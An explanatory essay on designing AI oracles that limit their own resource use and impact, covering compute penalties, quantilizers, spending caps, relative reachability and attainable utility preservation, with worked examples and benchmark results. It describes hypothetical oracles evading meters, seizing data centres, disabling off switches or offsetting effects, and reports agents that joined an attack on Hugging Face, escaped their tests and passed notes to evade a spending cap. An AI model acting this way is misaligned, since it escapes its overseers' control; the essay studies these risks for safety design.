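Isolated hardware keeps an oracle from getting more computers, but more computers would still improve its score. Other designs try to make the oracle stop thinking once its answer is good enough. In 2011, a LessWrong user proposed the simplest of these, a "Vizier AI" that gives its best guess from what it already knows. It is not allowed to perform experiments, expand its brainpower or ask the user what a question means.

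### A best guess from present knowledge

Each question to the Vizier starts a separate process, which the proposer called a demon. Its only goal is to answer that question truthfully, within the time requested, using the information available when the user asked. The demon can use the machine's existing computing power, and it disappears after answering. Demons can't communicate with one another, and no part of the system has a goal that covers several questions, so a demon has no reason to slant its answer to help a later one. If the owners want a cleverer Vizier, they can ask it what would make it cleverer and what the consequences would be, and then decide whether to modify it themselves.

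The proposer added the rules about experiments and brainpower after a commenter objected. The commenter imagined asking the original Vizier whether P equals NP, the open question of whether every puzzle whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve. He predicted that the Vizier would turn the universe into computronium, matter optimized for computing, to find out.

Another reader doubted that anyone could define the new rules. For example, it's unclear whether a person who takes notes on paper is expanding their brainpower. Taking notes isn't much like making computronium, but an AI that converted the Earth into memory would leave people about as badly off as one that converted it into computronium. The word "experiment" is just as hard to define.

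The difficulty is worse for a computer program than for a person. A program that multiplies two long numbers has to store intermediate results. This is a form of note-taking, so a strict rule against notes would stop the program from computing at all. Similarly, a program that simulates a thousand growing seasons with random weather is running experiments in its own memory.

A defender of the proposal replied that the rules applied to the box. The Vizier's inputs and outputs are ones and zeros, and it may run any simulations in between. The defender argued that it could gain control of the Earth only by manipulating its users, and that a demon that treats its one answer as final has no motive to do that. The sceptic then asked about tampering with the power supply, or switching components on and off fast enough to send radio signals to nearby devices.

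This defence relies on containment and the demon's short life instead of on definitions of experiments and brainpower. Designers might do better to measure how much computing the oracle uses, since they can do that without distinguishing an experiment from a calculation.

### Putting a price on computation

Once designers can measure how much computing an oracle does, they can lower its score for doing more. This idea comes from research on metareasoning, which means reasoning about how much to reason. By 1952, the statistician I.J. Good had distinguished two types of rationality. Type I follows the rules of decision theory no matter how much thinking that takes, while Type II takes into account the time and effort that thinking requires.

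Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, turned Type II rationality into a quantity that a program can estimate. The expected value of further computation is the expected improvement in the result minus the loss from computing, such as the harm caused by delay. In their example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and a program must recommend whether to put her on a ventilator. The recommendation depends on the probability that her lungs are failing. Calculating that probability exactly could take too long, but the program can improve a rough estimate step by step. An unnecessary ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of fatal pneumonia, but if her lungs are failing, delay could lead to cardiac arrest. The program should therefore keep calculating only while the expected improvement in its recommendation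 outweighs the expected harm from delay.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave a similar rule in 1991, which *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) applies to language models. Let $V(s_t)$ be the value of stopping after $t$ units of thought, and let $\kappa$ be the price of one more unit. The system continues as long as

$$E[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t] - V(s_t) > \kappa.$$

This version looks only one unit ahead, which works well for a forecast that improves gradually. It works less well for finding a proof, because an extra minute rarely turns half a proof into a whole one. A system looking for proofs would have to weigh the benefit of longer stretches of work against the resources they use.

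In the earlier example of an oracle with free energy, each tenfold rise in energy halved the chance of error, and the oracle never had a reason to stop. Suppose its designers now subtract 0.00001 from its score for every megawatt-hour, so that 1,000 MWh costs as much as one percentage point of error:

| Energy used (MWh) | Chance of error | Charge for energy | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.001% | 10.001% |
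| 10 | 5% | 0.01% | 5.01% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 1.25% | 1% | 2.25% |
| 10,000 | 0.625% | 10% | 10.625% |

The oracle stops at 1,000 MWh, with a 1.25% chance of error. The next step would remove 0.625 points of error and cost 9 points of score. (If the oracle could choose any amount of energy, it would stop at about 470 MWh, with an error of about 1.6%.)

The energy penalty doesn't have to be very precise, because any value between about 0.0000007 and 0.000014 per megawatt-hour leads to the same stopping point in the table. The oracle would take the tenth step, which uses about a third of the world's annual electricity, only if the designers set the penalty roughly a billion times too low. Unlike a fixed limit, the penalty also lets the oracle use more energy on questions where energy helps more.

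### Resources the meter doesn't count

The oracle loses points only for the computing its meter measures. If the meter is on the ministry's own server, the oracle loses 9 points for going from 1,000 to 10,000 MWh there, but none for doing the same computing in somebody else's data centre. The penalty gives the oracle a reason it didn't have before to prefer the unmetered machine. A penalty that misses some computing could therefore make stealing computing power more attractive than it would be with no penalty at all.

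Designers could count all the computing the oracle causes against its budget, wherever it happens. They would then have to decide whether that includes, for example, computing done by a program it leaves running on another machine, or by a computer that a contractor builds at its request. The recorded total is also a stored number that takes almost no energy to change, so it needs as much protection as the oracle's score.

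The penalty on computation also limits only how much the oracle thinks. Even if we could measure its computation perfectly, the penalty wouldn't stop the oracle from burning the wheat crop, because that takes little thought.

### Stopping when the answer is good enough

An oracle could stop at a fixed level of confidence instead of deciding at each step whether more thinking is worthwhile. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to language models that reason in writing before they answer. The software ends the reasoning when the model is confident enough, at the risk of a wrong answer. It also has a lower threshold for stopping on problems that look unsolvable, at the risk of stopping on one the model would have solved. The user decides how much risk to accept.

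Giving up early saves money and might also improve safety. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents mostly went outside their test when they couldn't solve their tasks. A rule that ended hopeless attempts would have given them less time to look for another way to pass, provided those attempts could be identified.

The only choice in *Conformal Thinking* is how long a model writes. A system that chooses among actions in the world could reach its threshold by drastic means, such as the plan to convert the galaxy, which passes Bostrom's 95% test.

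The problem is worse for hard questions. Suppose the ministry demands a 95% chance that the forecast will be within a million tonnes of the harvest, but the weather is too uncertain for any honest forecaster to achieve that. A plan to burn the crop and forecast zero would still meet the threshold, so the threshold excludes every harmless plan but allows plans that control the harvest. Telling the oracle to do nothing unless some plan meets the threshold doesn't help, because the harmful plans meet it.

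A system that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success might not stay that way. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that if such a system can modify itself, replacing itself with a maximizer is probably an acceptable plan, since a maximizer would be very likely to succeed. The change could also be much smaller, because at many points in its reasoning the system can choose the best candidate as easily as a random acceptable one, and the rule allows both.

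The system could pick at random from the acceptable plans. Its safety would then depend on what fraction of those plans were harmful, which would depend on where the plans came from.

### Choosing from the best of the ordinary plans

In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), dealt with both the random choice and the source of the plans through a design she called a quantilizer. It starts with a distribution of ordinary plans, such as one that gives each plan the probability that a human would carry it out. It ranks the plans by expected score, keeps the best fraction $q$, and chooses one of those at random, in proportion to its original probability. With $q = 0.01$, it picks from the best 1% of what people might do.

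Let $D(a)$ be the probability of plan $a$ among the ordinary plans, and $Q(a)$ the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. The plans it keeps have a total probability of $q$, so it divides each of their probabilities by $q$ to make them add up to 1. It gives the discarded plans a probability of zero. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that this also works when the cut-off falls in the middle of a plan's probability, so that for every plan

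$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

Now let $c(a)$ be the harm that plan $a$ does, where $c(a)$ is never negative. Multiplying both sides by the harm and adding up over all plans gives

$$E_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{E_D[c]}{q}.$$

The expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times the expected harm of the ordinary plans. The designers don't need to know which plans are harmful or include harm in the score.

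Suppose a human analyst, when asked for a harvest forecast, would burn the crop one time in a million. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ would burn it at most one time in ten thousand. A system that maximized its score would burn it every time if that were the highest-scoring plan.

A cruder procedure has the same guarantee and may be easier to picture. The oracle draws 100 ordinary plans at random and carries out the best one. It can burn the crop only if the plan to do so is among the 100, and the probability of that is at most 100 in a million.

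Taylor also proved that, given only a limit on the expected harm of ordinary plans, no other method can score higher with an equally good guarantee. *When to use quantilization* explains that if a method makes any plan much more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was, all the hidden harm might lie in that plan. A maximizer is the extreme case, since it puts all its probability on one plan.

A quantilizer is also less likely than a threshold-based system to build a maximizer. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), if delegating to another machine is bizarre compared with the ordinary plans, the quantilizer will avoid it even when that machine would get a higher score. It may still delegate, but at most $1/q$ times as often as a person would.

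### How safe the ordinary plans have to be

The bound is relative to the quantilizer's ordinary plans, so it guarantees little if those plans are dangerous. They could be dangerous if they were based on the behavior of an existing AI model. About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched in July, or more than 0.7%, joined the attack on Hugging Face. For a quantilizer based on those agents with $q = 0.01$, the bound on the chance of joining such an attack would be above 70%.

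Human behaviour is probably safer, but the designers have to turn it into a distribution. A very accurate model of one analyst might predict with near certainty that she will open last year's spreadsheet. Then even the best 1% of her distribution may consist of opening the spreadsheet, in which case the quantilizer adds nothing. A less accurate model would give more varied plans, but some of the variety would come from the model's mistakes. Rare harms are also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that the chance of a harmful plan is below one in a million, the designers would have to check about three million sampled plans and find no harm in any of them.

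The guarantee also requires a limit on how much good a plan can do beyond its score. Suppose half of the ordinary plans do 100 units of harm and the other half do 100 units of good, none of which the score counts. Their average harm is zero, but a quantilizer could keep only the harmful plans. Carey proves that when hidden good and hidden harm are both unlimited, the only method with any guarantee is to copy the ordinary plans exactly. This is less of a problem for an oracle, because the unplanned side effects of computing a forecast seldom do much good.

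Carey tested quantilizers on three modified video games, giving each system a misleading score and recordings of human play. In one game, the system controlled a simulated hopping robot and earned points for leaning forward, though the real aim was to travel. A system trained to maximize the score leaned forward until it fell over. Maximizers exploited the score in all three games, and quantilizers achieved more of the real aim than maximizers did. But quantilizers substantially beat plain imitation of the players only with the hopping robot, and only at $q = 0.01$. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, so the paper's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is too generous. The pinball game had only 380 recordings, so its best 1% was about four recordings.

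A quantilizer also becomes less safe as it becomes more powerful. Suppose ordinary mathematical work would lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis one time in a million. To have a good chance of finding the proof, a quantilizer would need a $q$ of about one in a million. There would then be no useful limit on the probability of an equally rare catastrophic plan. Quantilizers therefore suit questions where the best 1% of human effort is good enough, such as a harvest forecast, but people who want superhuman oracles usually have harder questions in mind.

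### Repeated choices

A small risk per question adds up. A quantilizer that burns the crop one time in ten thousand has about a 63% chance of burning it at least once in 10,000 forecasts, compared with about 1% for human analysts. That is too high for the ministry, even though the quantilizer is still within its limit of 100 times the human risk.

A quantilizer is more dangerous when it chooses each step of a plan separately. Suppose breaking into a data centre takes three steps, and at each one an analyst would take the harmful option one time in a hundred, so the analyst would complete the break-in one time in a million. A quantilizer that applies $q = 0.01$ to each step picks from the best 1% of options. If the harmful option always scores best, it makes up that 1%, so the quantilizer takes it at every step and always completes the break-in. Each step makes the harmful option 100 times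 more likely, which is within the bound, but over three steps these factors multiply to $100^3$, or one million.

Designers can avoid this by having the oracle choose a whole plan at once, which keeps the multiplier at 100. But they then need a distribution of complete plans, including what people would do after each possible setback. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of a series of decisions. Its algorithm runs in polynomial time, so the computing it needs doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The method generalizes quantilizing in repeated games under the assumption that costs are independent. A break-in made up of individually harmless steps would probably violate that assumption.

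How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization. In a related practice, developers who train language models from human feedback commonly penalize the model for moving away from an earlier version, as a commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* observes. But because that penalty measures the average change, it can stay small while a plan with a one-in-a-billion chance becomes a million times more likely, which a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ would never allow.

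### Limits on tokens, time and money

In practice, developers mostly limit computing from outside, by capping the number of tokens (words or parts of words) a model may write, the time it may take, or the money it may spend. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) describes a simple way to control the number of tokens, whatever the model would otherwise do. When the model reaches the limit, the software inserts the marker that ends its reasoning, so the model has to answer. If the model starts to finish early, the software can add "Wait" to keep it going.

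Longer reasoning doesn't always help. In the same experiments, two models became less accurate after writing more than about 12,000 tokens. Accuracy on easy problems was best at about 1,500 tokens, while the hardest problems benefited from up to about 8,000. *MetaCtrl* (2026) treats such overthinking as a failure to judge whether further reasoning is worthwhile, and adds a separate controller to make that judgment. The oracle could still have a reason to seek more computing power, because the drop in accuracy is a weakness of particular models. A better system could keep its earlier answer or use the extra power to make several independent attempts.

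Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, has published unusually detailed figures on how a spending cap limits the answers AI models can produce. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were unsolved in August 2026. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with each attempt ending after 72 hours of work or $300 of spending. The models had to write their proofs or disproofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, at a cost of $218 and $247. The other four models solved none.

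With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five in all. Those attempts cost over $220,000, about eleven times the price of a full run at $300 per conjecture, but the 14 successful ones account for only about $4,600. Another 172 attempts, on 56 of the remaining conjectures, failed. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cautions that the extra attempts were unsystematic, with varying budgets and software, so they don't show how success rises with spending. Still, the cheapest solutions to the three additional conjectures cost $363, $405 and $617, so a strict $300 limit would have ruled out all of them.

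One of these solutions was found only because the software underestimated Astra's spending, though nobody had tampered with it. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the software used the rates of an older model, which were about half as high. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had really spent between $545 and $572. During the main run, Astra disproved a conjecture that Erdős had worked on since 1931, at a true cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom excluded the result from the official score once they knew the real prices.

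A failed $300 attempt is also weak evidence that a problem is beyond AI. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions, according to Epoch AI's benchmark results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month.

### A cap and a system that doesn't want more

A spending cap stops the oracle without changing its objective. If the oracle is scored only on correct answers, it could still score higher with more money, so it would benefit from getting around the cap. A penalty for resource use can remove that incentive because it is part of the objective. In the energy example, the oracle stops when using another megawatt-hour of metered energy would lower its score, so it has no incentive to use more.

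If a capped oracle's energy limit rises from 1,000 to 10,000 MWh, it uses all 10,000. The oracle that pays for energy uses only 1,000 MWh when offered the same amount. But if someone offers free, unmetered energy, both will take as much as they can get.

In Epoch's main run, every attempt in which Astra found neither a proof nor a disproof continued until the meter reached the $300 limit. Epoch had built the software to keep Astra working until it solved the problem or reached a limit, so the run isn't good evidence about whether Astra would have stopped by itself. Astra had a tool that showed its remaining budget, and it paced its work accordingly. It had no network connection through which it could have looked for more computing power.

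Developers can train a model to use a limited budget well. *ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) first teaches a model to predict how much reasoning a problem will need and whether it is worth attempting, then trains it on several problems that share one strict token limit. Tokens used on a hopeless problem are unavailable for the others, so the model has a reason to limit its computing on each problem, at least within the budget. But it would still solve more problems with a larger budget, and a model that plans its token use carefully may be better at recognizing how useful an extra source of computing would be.

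Caps on single runs also don't limit work that continues from one run to another. One of OpenAI's July agents got around its cap this way by passing its notes to another agent that had more money left.

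## An oracle penalised for its effects on the world

Penalising an oracle for the computing it uses does not protect the wheat crop or any computer whose use isn't metered. Designers could instead lower the oracle's score for every effect it has on the world apart from its answer. This one rule would cover the crop, the ministry's own server and everyone else's data centres.

The strictest version of the rule forbids any effect on the world. No machine could obey it, because even the tiny gravitational pull of Yudkowsky's spinning hard drive can eventually alter the weather. In *Dreams of Friendliness* he expected people to object that a shift of a neutron's width doesn't count. He replied that it is as real as the effect of firing a cannon at something, and that we miss it only because we see badly at small scales.

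Making the penalty infinite doesn't help. Yudkowsky argued that even a tiny, unavoidable probability of incurring it ruins the objective, because a tiny fraction of infinity is still infinite. He thought people who ask for such a penalty picture effects as separate rays that the machine emits and could simply switch off.

### Asking for small effects

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses the term "domesticity" for giving an AI goals that limit the scale of its ambitions and activities. Bostrom thinks it would be extremely hard to specify how a superintelligence should behave in every situation, but perhaps feasible to specify a goal that keeps it to a small scale and a few kinds of action. An oracle's goal might be to answer correctly while minimizing its impact on the world, except for the effects of giving accurate and non-manipulative answers. He thinks this would combine well with containment,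 because the oracle would be both unable and unwilling to leave its box.

A finite penalty can handle an effect as small as a neutron's width, because that effect adds almost nothing to the penalty and about the same amount whatever the oracle does. Effects on the weather are harder to handle. The actual storms with and without the oracle would soon differ, so under a measure that compared them, every option would score as if it had moved hurricanes. Bostrom warns that a measure of impact has to match people's sense of what is large and small, or the oracle will make bad trade-offs. Yudkowsky's 2001 check uses one crude measure, grams of matter.

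### A world in which nobody switched the oracle on

In 2012, Armstrong asked LessWrong's readers to help with the mathematics of an AI with reduced impact. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, developed the idea more fully. They give the AI the objective

$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where $u$ rewards the task, $R$ measures impact and $\mu$ sets the weight of the penalty. They put an upper limit on $u$ but none on $R$, so that no amount of success can pay for unlimited disruption. An oracle's accuracy score already has such a limit, because no answer can be better than perfect.

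Measuring impact requires a baseline, a description of how things would otherwise have gone. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the AI was never switched on. To make that world possible, they suggest sending the switch-on signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let $X$ be the event that the signal arrives and $\neg X$ the event that the gas blocks it. The AI's impact is then the difference between its predictions about the world given $X$ and given $\neg X$.

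Comparing expectations solves the problem of the storms. Suppose the chance of a hurricane on some day next year is 3%. The spinning hard drive might affect whether the hurricane comes, but the oracle can't predict which way, so it expects a 3% chance whether or not the drive spins. Burning the wheat, by contrast, changes the expected harvest from 28 million tonnes to zero. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, which leads him to vote for Alice, who narrowly wins. They count this as low impact because many minor events could have swung such a close election.

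They would describe the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Nobody has to measure these. The AI only estimates how its plans would change their probabilities, and the hope is that no plan for seizing great power could leave them all alone. Designers have to leave out the AI's own electricity use, but they could include the whole county's. If $V_w$ is the list of values in a world $w$, one possible measure is

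$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|.$$

This formula can miss large changes, because any exact list of so many values is extremely improbable. With a hundred independent variables, each equally likely to take either of two values, each possible list has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. An oracle could move the world to a completely different set of lists, and $R$ would still be only about $10^{-30}$ if the new outcome was as hard to predict in detail as the old one. Adding up all the differences, instead of taking the largest, would detect such a change. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of the maximum could also work.

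Another possible measure of the AI's impact is how hard the AI would be to detect. If nobody today could tell whether a certain person lived in 19th-century London, that person probably had very little impact. An ideal investigator might be given random pieces of data about the future until the evidence favoured one hypothesis, AI or no AI, by ten to one. An AI that optimised the world would leave traces everywhere, so the investigator would need little data. (The formula in the paper is backwards, since its penalty rises with the amount of data needed.) Containment has an unusual purpose in this design, which is to hide whether the AI is running so that news of it doesn't change the world.

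### Keeping options open

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) measures a system's impact by which situations it can still bring about. Earlier methods penalized a system if it could no longer return to the baseline. They gave the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, because the system can't return to the baseline in either case.

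Relative reachability counts how much the system has put out of reach. Let $\text{reach}(x; s)$ be 1 if the system can get from situation $x$ to situation $s$, and 0 if it can't. (Another version gives lower values to situations that take more steps to reach.) If $x$ is the present situation, $x'$ the baseline and $|S|$ the number of possible situations, the penalty is

$$d(x; x') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s} \max\big(\text{reach}(x'; s) - \text{reach}(x; s),\ 0\big).$$

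Suppose there are ten possible situations, and the oracle could have reached all of them if it had done nothing. If burning the crop makes eight of them unreachable, the penalty is 0.8. If printing a page with the last of the ink makes one unreachable, the penalty is 0.1.

The formula penalises an oracle for losing options but not for gaining them. An oracle that takes over an idle data centre loses no options and gains many, so its penalty is zero. The Riemann machine would incur no penalty for its first thousand computers, and would be penalised only once it did something it couldn't reverse, such as dismantling a planet.

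### Counting gains as well as losses

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, penalized changes in both directions. Designers using attainable utility preservation (AUP) give the system a list of auxiliary goals besides its real one. For each auxiliary goal $i$, the system estimates $Q_i(s,a)$, how well it could achieve that goal if it took action $a$ in situation $s$ and pursued the goal as well as possible from then on. It compares this with $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for one step. If $R(s,a)$ is the ordinary reward, the system maximizes

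$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The fraction is the total change in what the system could achieve, divided by what it could achieve after doing nothing. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses in a system's ability to achieve goals, because a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it from avoiding shutdown. Avoiding shutdown makes a system better able to achieve nearly every goal. The same reasoning applies to an oracle's hardware, which is also useful for nearly every goal.

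Suppose the ministry's oracle can forecast the harvest on its own machine, for an expected accuracy score of 0.90, or take over an idle data centre, for a score of 0.95. It can break in because of a security gap that the owners will close within the hour. The invented numbers below give its ability, measured after that hour, to achieve three auxiliary goals:

| Auxiliary goal | After doing nothing | After using its own machine | After taking the data centre |
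|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring large numbers | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Rendering films | 20 | 19 | 60 |
| Keeping the ministry's files in order | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The total after doing nothing is 50. Using its own machine changes the total by 1, a proportion of 0.02, while taking the data centre changes it by 70, a proportion of 1.4. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the first option is worth $0.90 - 0.01 = 0.89$ and the second $0.95 - 0.70 = 0.25$. Doing nothing is worth 0. The oracle therefore stays on its own machine, and would do so for any $\lambda$ between about 0.036 and 45. If the penalty counted only losses, taking the data centre would incur no penalty, and the oracle would choose it because it would be worth 0.95, compared with 0.89 for using its own machine.

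Unlike a penalty on energy use, this penalty doesn't depend on whether the data centre is metered, but it does depend on the owners closing the gap that lets the oracle take over. If they leave it open, the oracle can do nothing now and still take over a moment later, so its abilities after doing nothing are almost as great as after the takeover. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, each step of delay reduces a goal's value by 0.4%. At that rate, the proportional change from taking the data centre drops from 1.4 to about 0.003, and taking it scores 0.948, against about 0.90 for the alternative.

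Turner and colleagues describe the same flaw in a system that has two steps in which to disable its off switch. The penalty for disabling it immediately is small, because after one step of doing nothing the system could still disable it on the next. They fix this by comparing outcomes after the system has done nothing for several steps, by which time an untouched switch has shut it down. The fix works because the chance to disable the switch passes during the wait, so it doesn't help with a security gap that stays open for years.

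### Tests in grid worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds. In four of them, the agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal square, and each world had a different possible side effect: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's off switch or stopping a moving pallet. In the fifth, the agent earned the point by saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, and the side effect was putting the vase back. Every side effect carried a 2-point penalty that the agent never observed.

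The agents had 30 auxiliary goals, each of which assigned a random value between 0 and 1 to every situation. With $\lambda = 0.67$, AUP avoided all five side effects. An ordinary learning agent wedged the crate, bumped into the person and disabled the switch. Relative reachability failed in the switch and vase tests. As few as five random goals were enough for AUP. This supports the idea that an action that seriously affects one goal usually affects many others.

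However, the version that passed all five tests planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. A version that learned without such a model disabled the off switch. Giving every situation a random value is also easy in a world with only a few squares. For larger tasks, Turner and colleagues suggest using goals that the system learned in earlier work, which for a harvest oracle would presumably need to include some that involve wheat.

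### Undoing the effects of an answer

The baseline can itself create bad incentives, as Krakovna and colleagues showed in three other grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent merely has to reach a goal square. Another has the vase on its belt, with a reward for taking it off. In the third, the agent has to move a box out of its way, and the shortest route pushes the box into a corner for good. The table shows the typical results for relative reachability in the version that gives lower values to distant situations:

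| Compared with | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting situation | Takes the sushi away | Safe | Safe |
| Doing nothing from the start | Safe | Puts the vase back to break | Safe |
| Doing nothing at the latest step | Safe | Safe | Safe |

An agent penalised for changes from the starting situation takes the sushi because the customer would otherwise eat it, which would be a permanent change. An oracle penalised for any change since planting day would similarly try to stop the harvest. When the baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, the agent collects its reward and then returns the vase. The vase would have broken without the agent, so breaking it brings the world back to the baseline, which is called offsetting. Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase, so the penalties caused the bad behaviour. The older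 measure, which covers only whether the system can return to the baseline, failed the box test whichever baseline was used.

An example from LessWrong shows how far an oracle could go to offset its effects. The oracle foresees that its answer will lead a researcher to break up with their partner. The couple would have stayed together if nobody had asked the question, so the oracle does everything it can to reunite them. This might take far more influence than causing the break-up did, but a measure that compares only the end results wouldn't count that influence if it left no trace.

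An oracle can't always avoid affecting the world by staying silent. Suppose someone asks whether a certain program will ever stop running, and a yes would prove a theorem that leads to a new source of energy. Refusing to answer might reveal that the question was important. If the oracle can foresee both effects, none of its harmless options returns the world to the baseline, and it may look for a drastic option that does.

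Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes the oracle's incentive to undo the effects of its answer. Once the oracle has printed the answer, the answer's consequences are part of the baseline, so reuniting a couple who separated because of it would count as a new impact. But the oracle may also be penalised for harmless tidying, such as closing a network connection it opened a minute ago. The comparison must also include later effects, or the oracle could put a vase on a conveyor belt and not be penalised when the vase breaks.

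Doing nothing may be a poor baseline for measuring an AI's effects. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an AI driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any point would cause a crash. The AI would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

### How heavy the penalty should be

Designers could start with a penalty weight $\mu$ so large that the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful. Turner and colleagues think this can work, since in the crate world the agent became useful before it became harmful. Armstrong and Levinstein worry more that designers might lower $\mu$ a million times without any effect, then skip the safe range and reach the dangerous one in the next step. There may be no safe range, because even the news that the AI did something could affect economic policy or the future of AI.

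The grid-world results don't settle this. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designers really wanted. The designers of a real oracle wouldn't have that measure, and if they did, they could use it as the objective.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, set the weight automatically and adapted AUP to language models. Instead of estimating how well a system could pursue auxiliary goals, they have several weaker models score each possible action. The penalty is the total difference between those scores and the scores of a cautious default action. After each step, the software updates the weight:

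$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\ell_t$ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the user will accept, and $\eta$ controls how fast the weight adjusts. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, one harmful action raises the weight by 0.095 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful action, which holds the long-run rate of harm at one in twenty.

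Overman and Bayati tested this in text adventure games that track ethical violations such as stealing and betrayal. In ten 100-step runs of one game, the model's rate of avoidable violations was 21.5% without a penalty. With a penalty and a target of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7%, and the average reward hardly changed (54.0 without the penalty, 55.5 with it). A stricter target of 5% lowered the rate to 6.2% but cut the reward to 39.5. In a separate programming test, weaker models also limited how often a stronger model's deliberately harmful work got through.

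Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm won't exceed the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations. But the proof requires a default action that never does harm and feedback on whether each action did. The method also learns from its failures, which is acceptable when the failure is stealing in a game, but a ministry can't let its oracle burn one crop in twenty, or even one, to find the right weight. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

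Adjusting the penalty's weight doesn't help if the oracle can change how it calculates the penalty. In Armstrong and Levinstein's design, the AI estimates the penalty $R$ itself, using its own probabilities. They mention an argument that an AI committed to low impact would keep that commitment when it modified itself, but they don't find it fully reassuring.

### Small effects that add up

An oracle might also avoid a large penalty by growing gradually. Suppose its ability to achieve every auxiliary goal is proportional to the number of servers it controls. AUP divides each change in this ability by the oracle's ability just before the change, so going from one server to 1,000 in a single step incurs a penalty of 999. If the oracle adds one server at a time, the penalties are 1, a half, a third and so on, totalling about 7.5 by the time it reaches 1,000. A fixed denominator would remove the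 advantage of growing gradually, but the penalty would no longer adjust automatically to the oracle's situation.

Penalising each oracle for its own impact can fail to limit the combined impact of many oracles. If a million ministries each run one, and each oracle takes over a single extra server, no oracle has much impact but together they take a million servers. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist. They describe this as a patch for one problem, and note that people stop patching when they run out of objections, which may happen before the design is safe.

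### Side effects of language-model agents

In *Low-impact agency*, a review of this research, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe low impact as the "do nothing else" part of a task and say it is still hard to formalize. Some recent work on language-model agents avoids this difficulty by checking an agent's actions against a list of what the user allowed. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces such a test, with 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. Any change the agent makes outside the permitted set counts as collateral damage, such as a comment on an internal ticket about an outage when the user asked only for a reply to a customer's email about it.

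Eleven models each attempted every task, for a total of 2,211 runs. They made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs, ranging from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The rate was 12.8% among runs that met the user's goal, but this includes ambiguous requests, where the test counts the goal as met whatever the agent does. When the request was clear, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change. The agents had no accuracy score to improve, so these mistakes look more like overeager helpfulness than a search for resources.

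A permission list could work well for an oracle, whose permitted actions are few. The harvest oracle may read the weather data, use its own memory and print a number, so taking over a data centre is outside the list. Nobody has to define a baseline world, and the oracle has nothing to gain by offsetting. But the test detects only changes made through recorded tools, and it counts a misplaced comment the same as a deleted calendar. A list can also permit too much. The July agents, for example, wrote their messages in a shared service that had a legitimate use.

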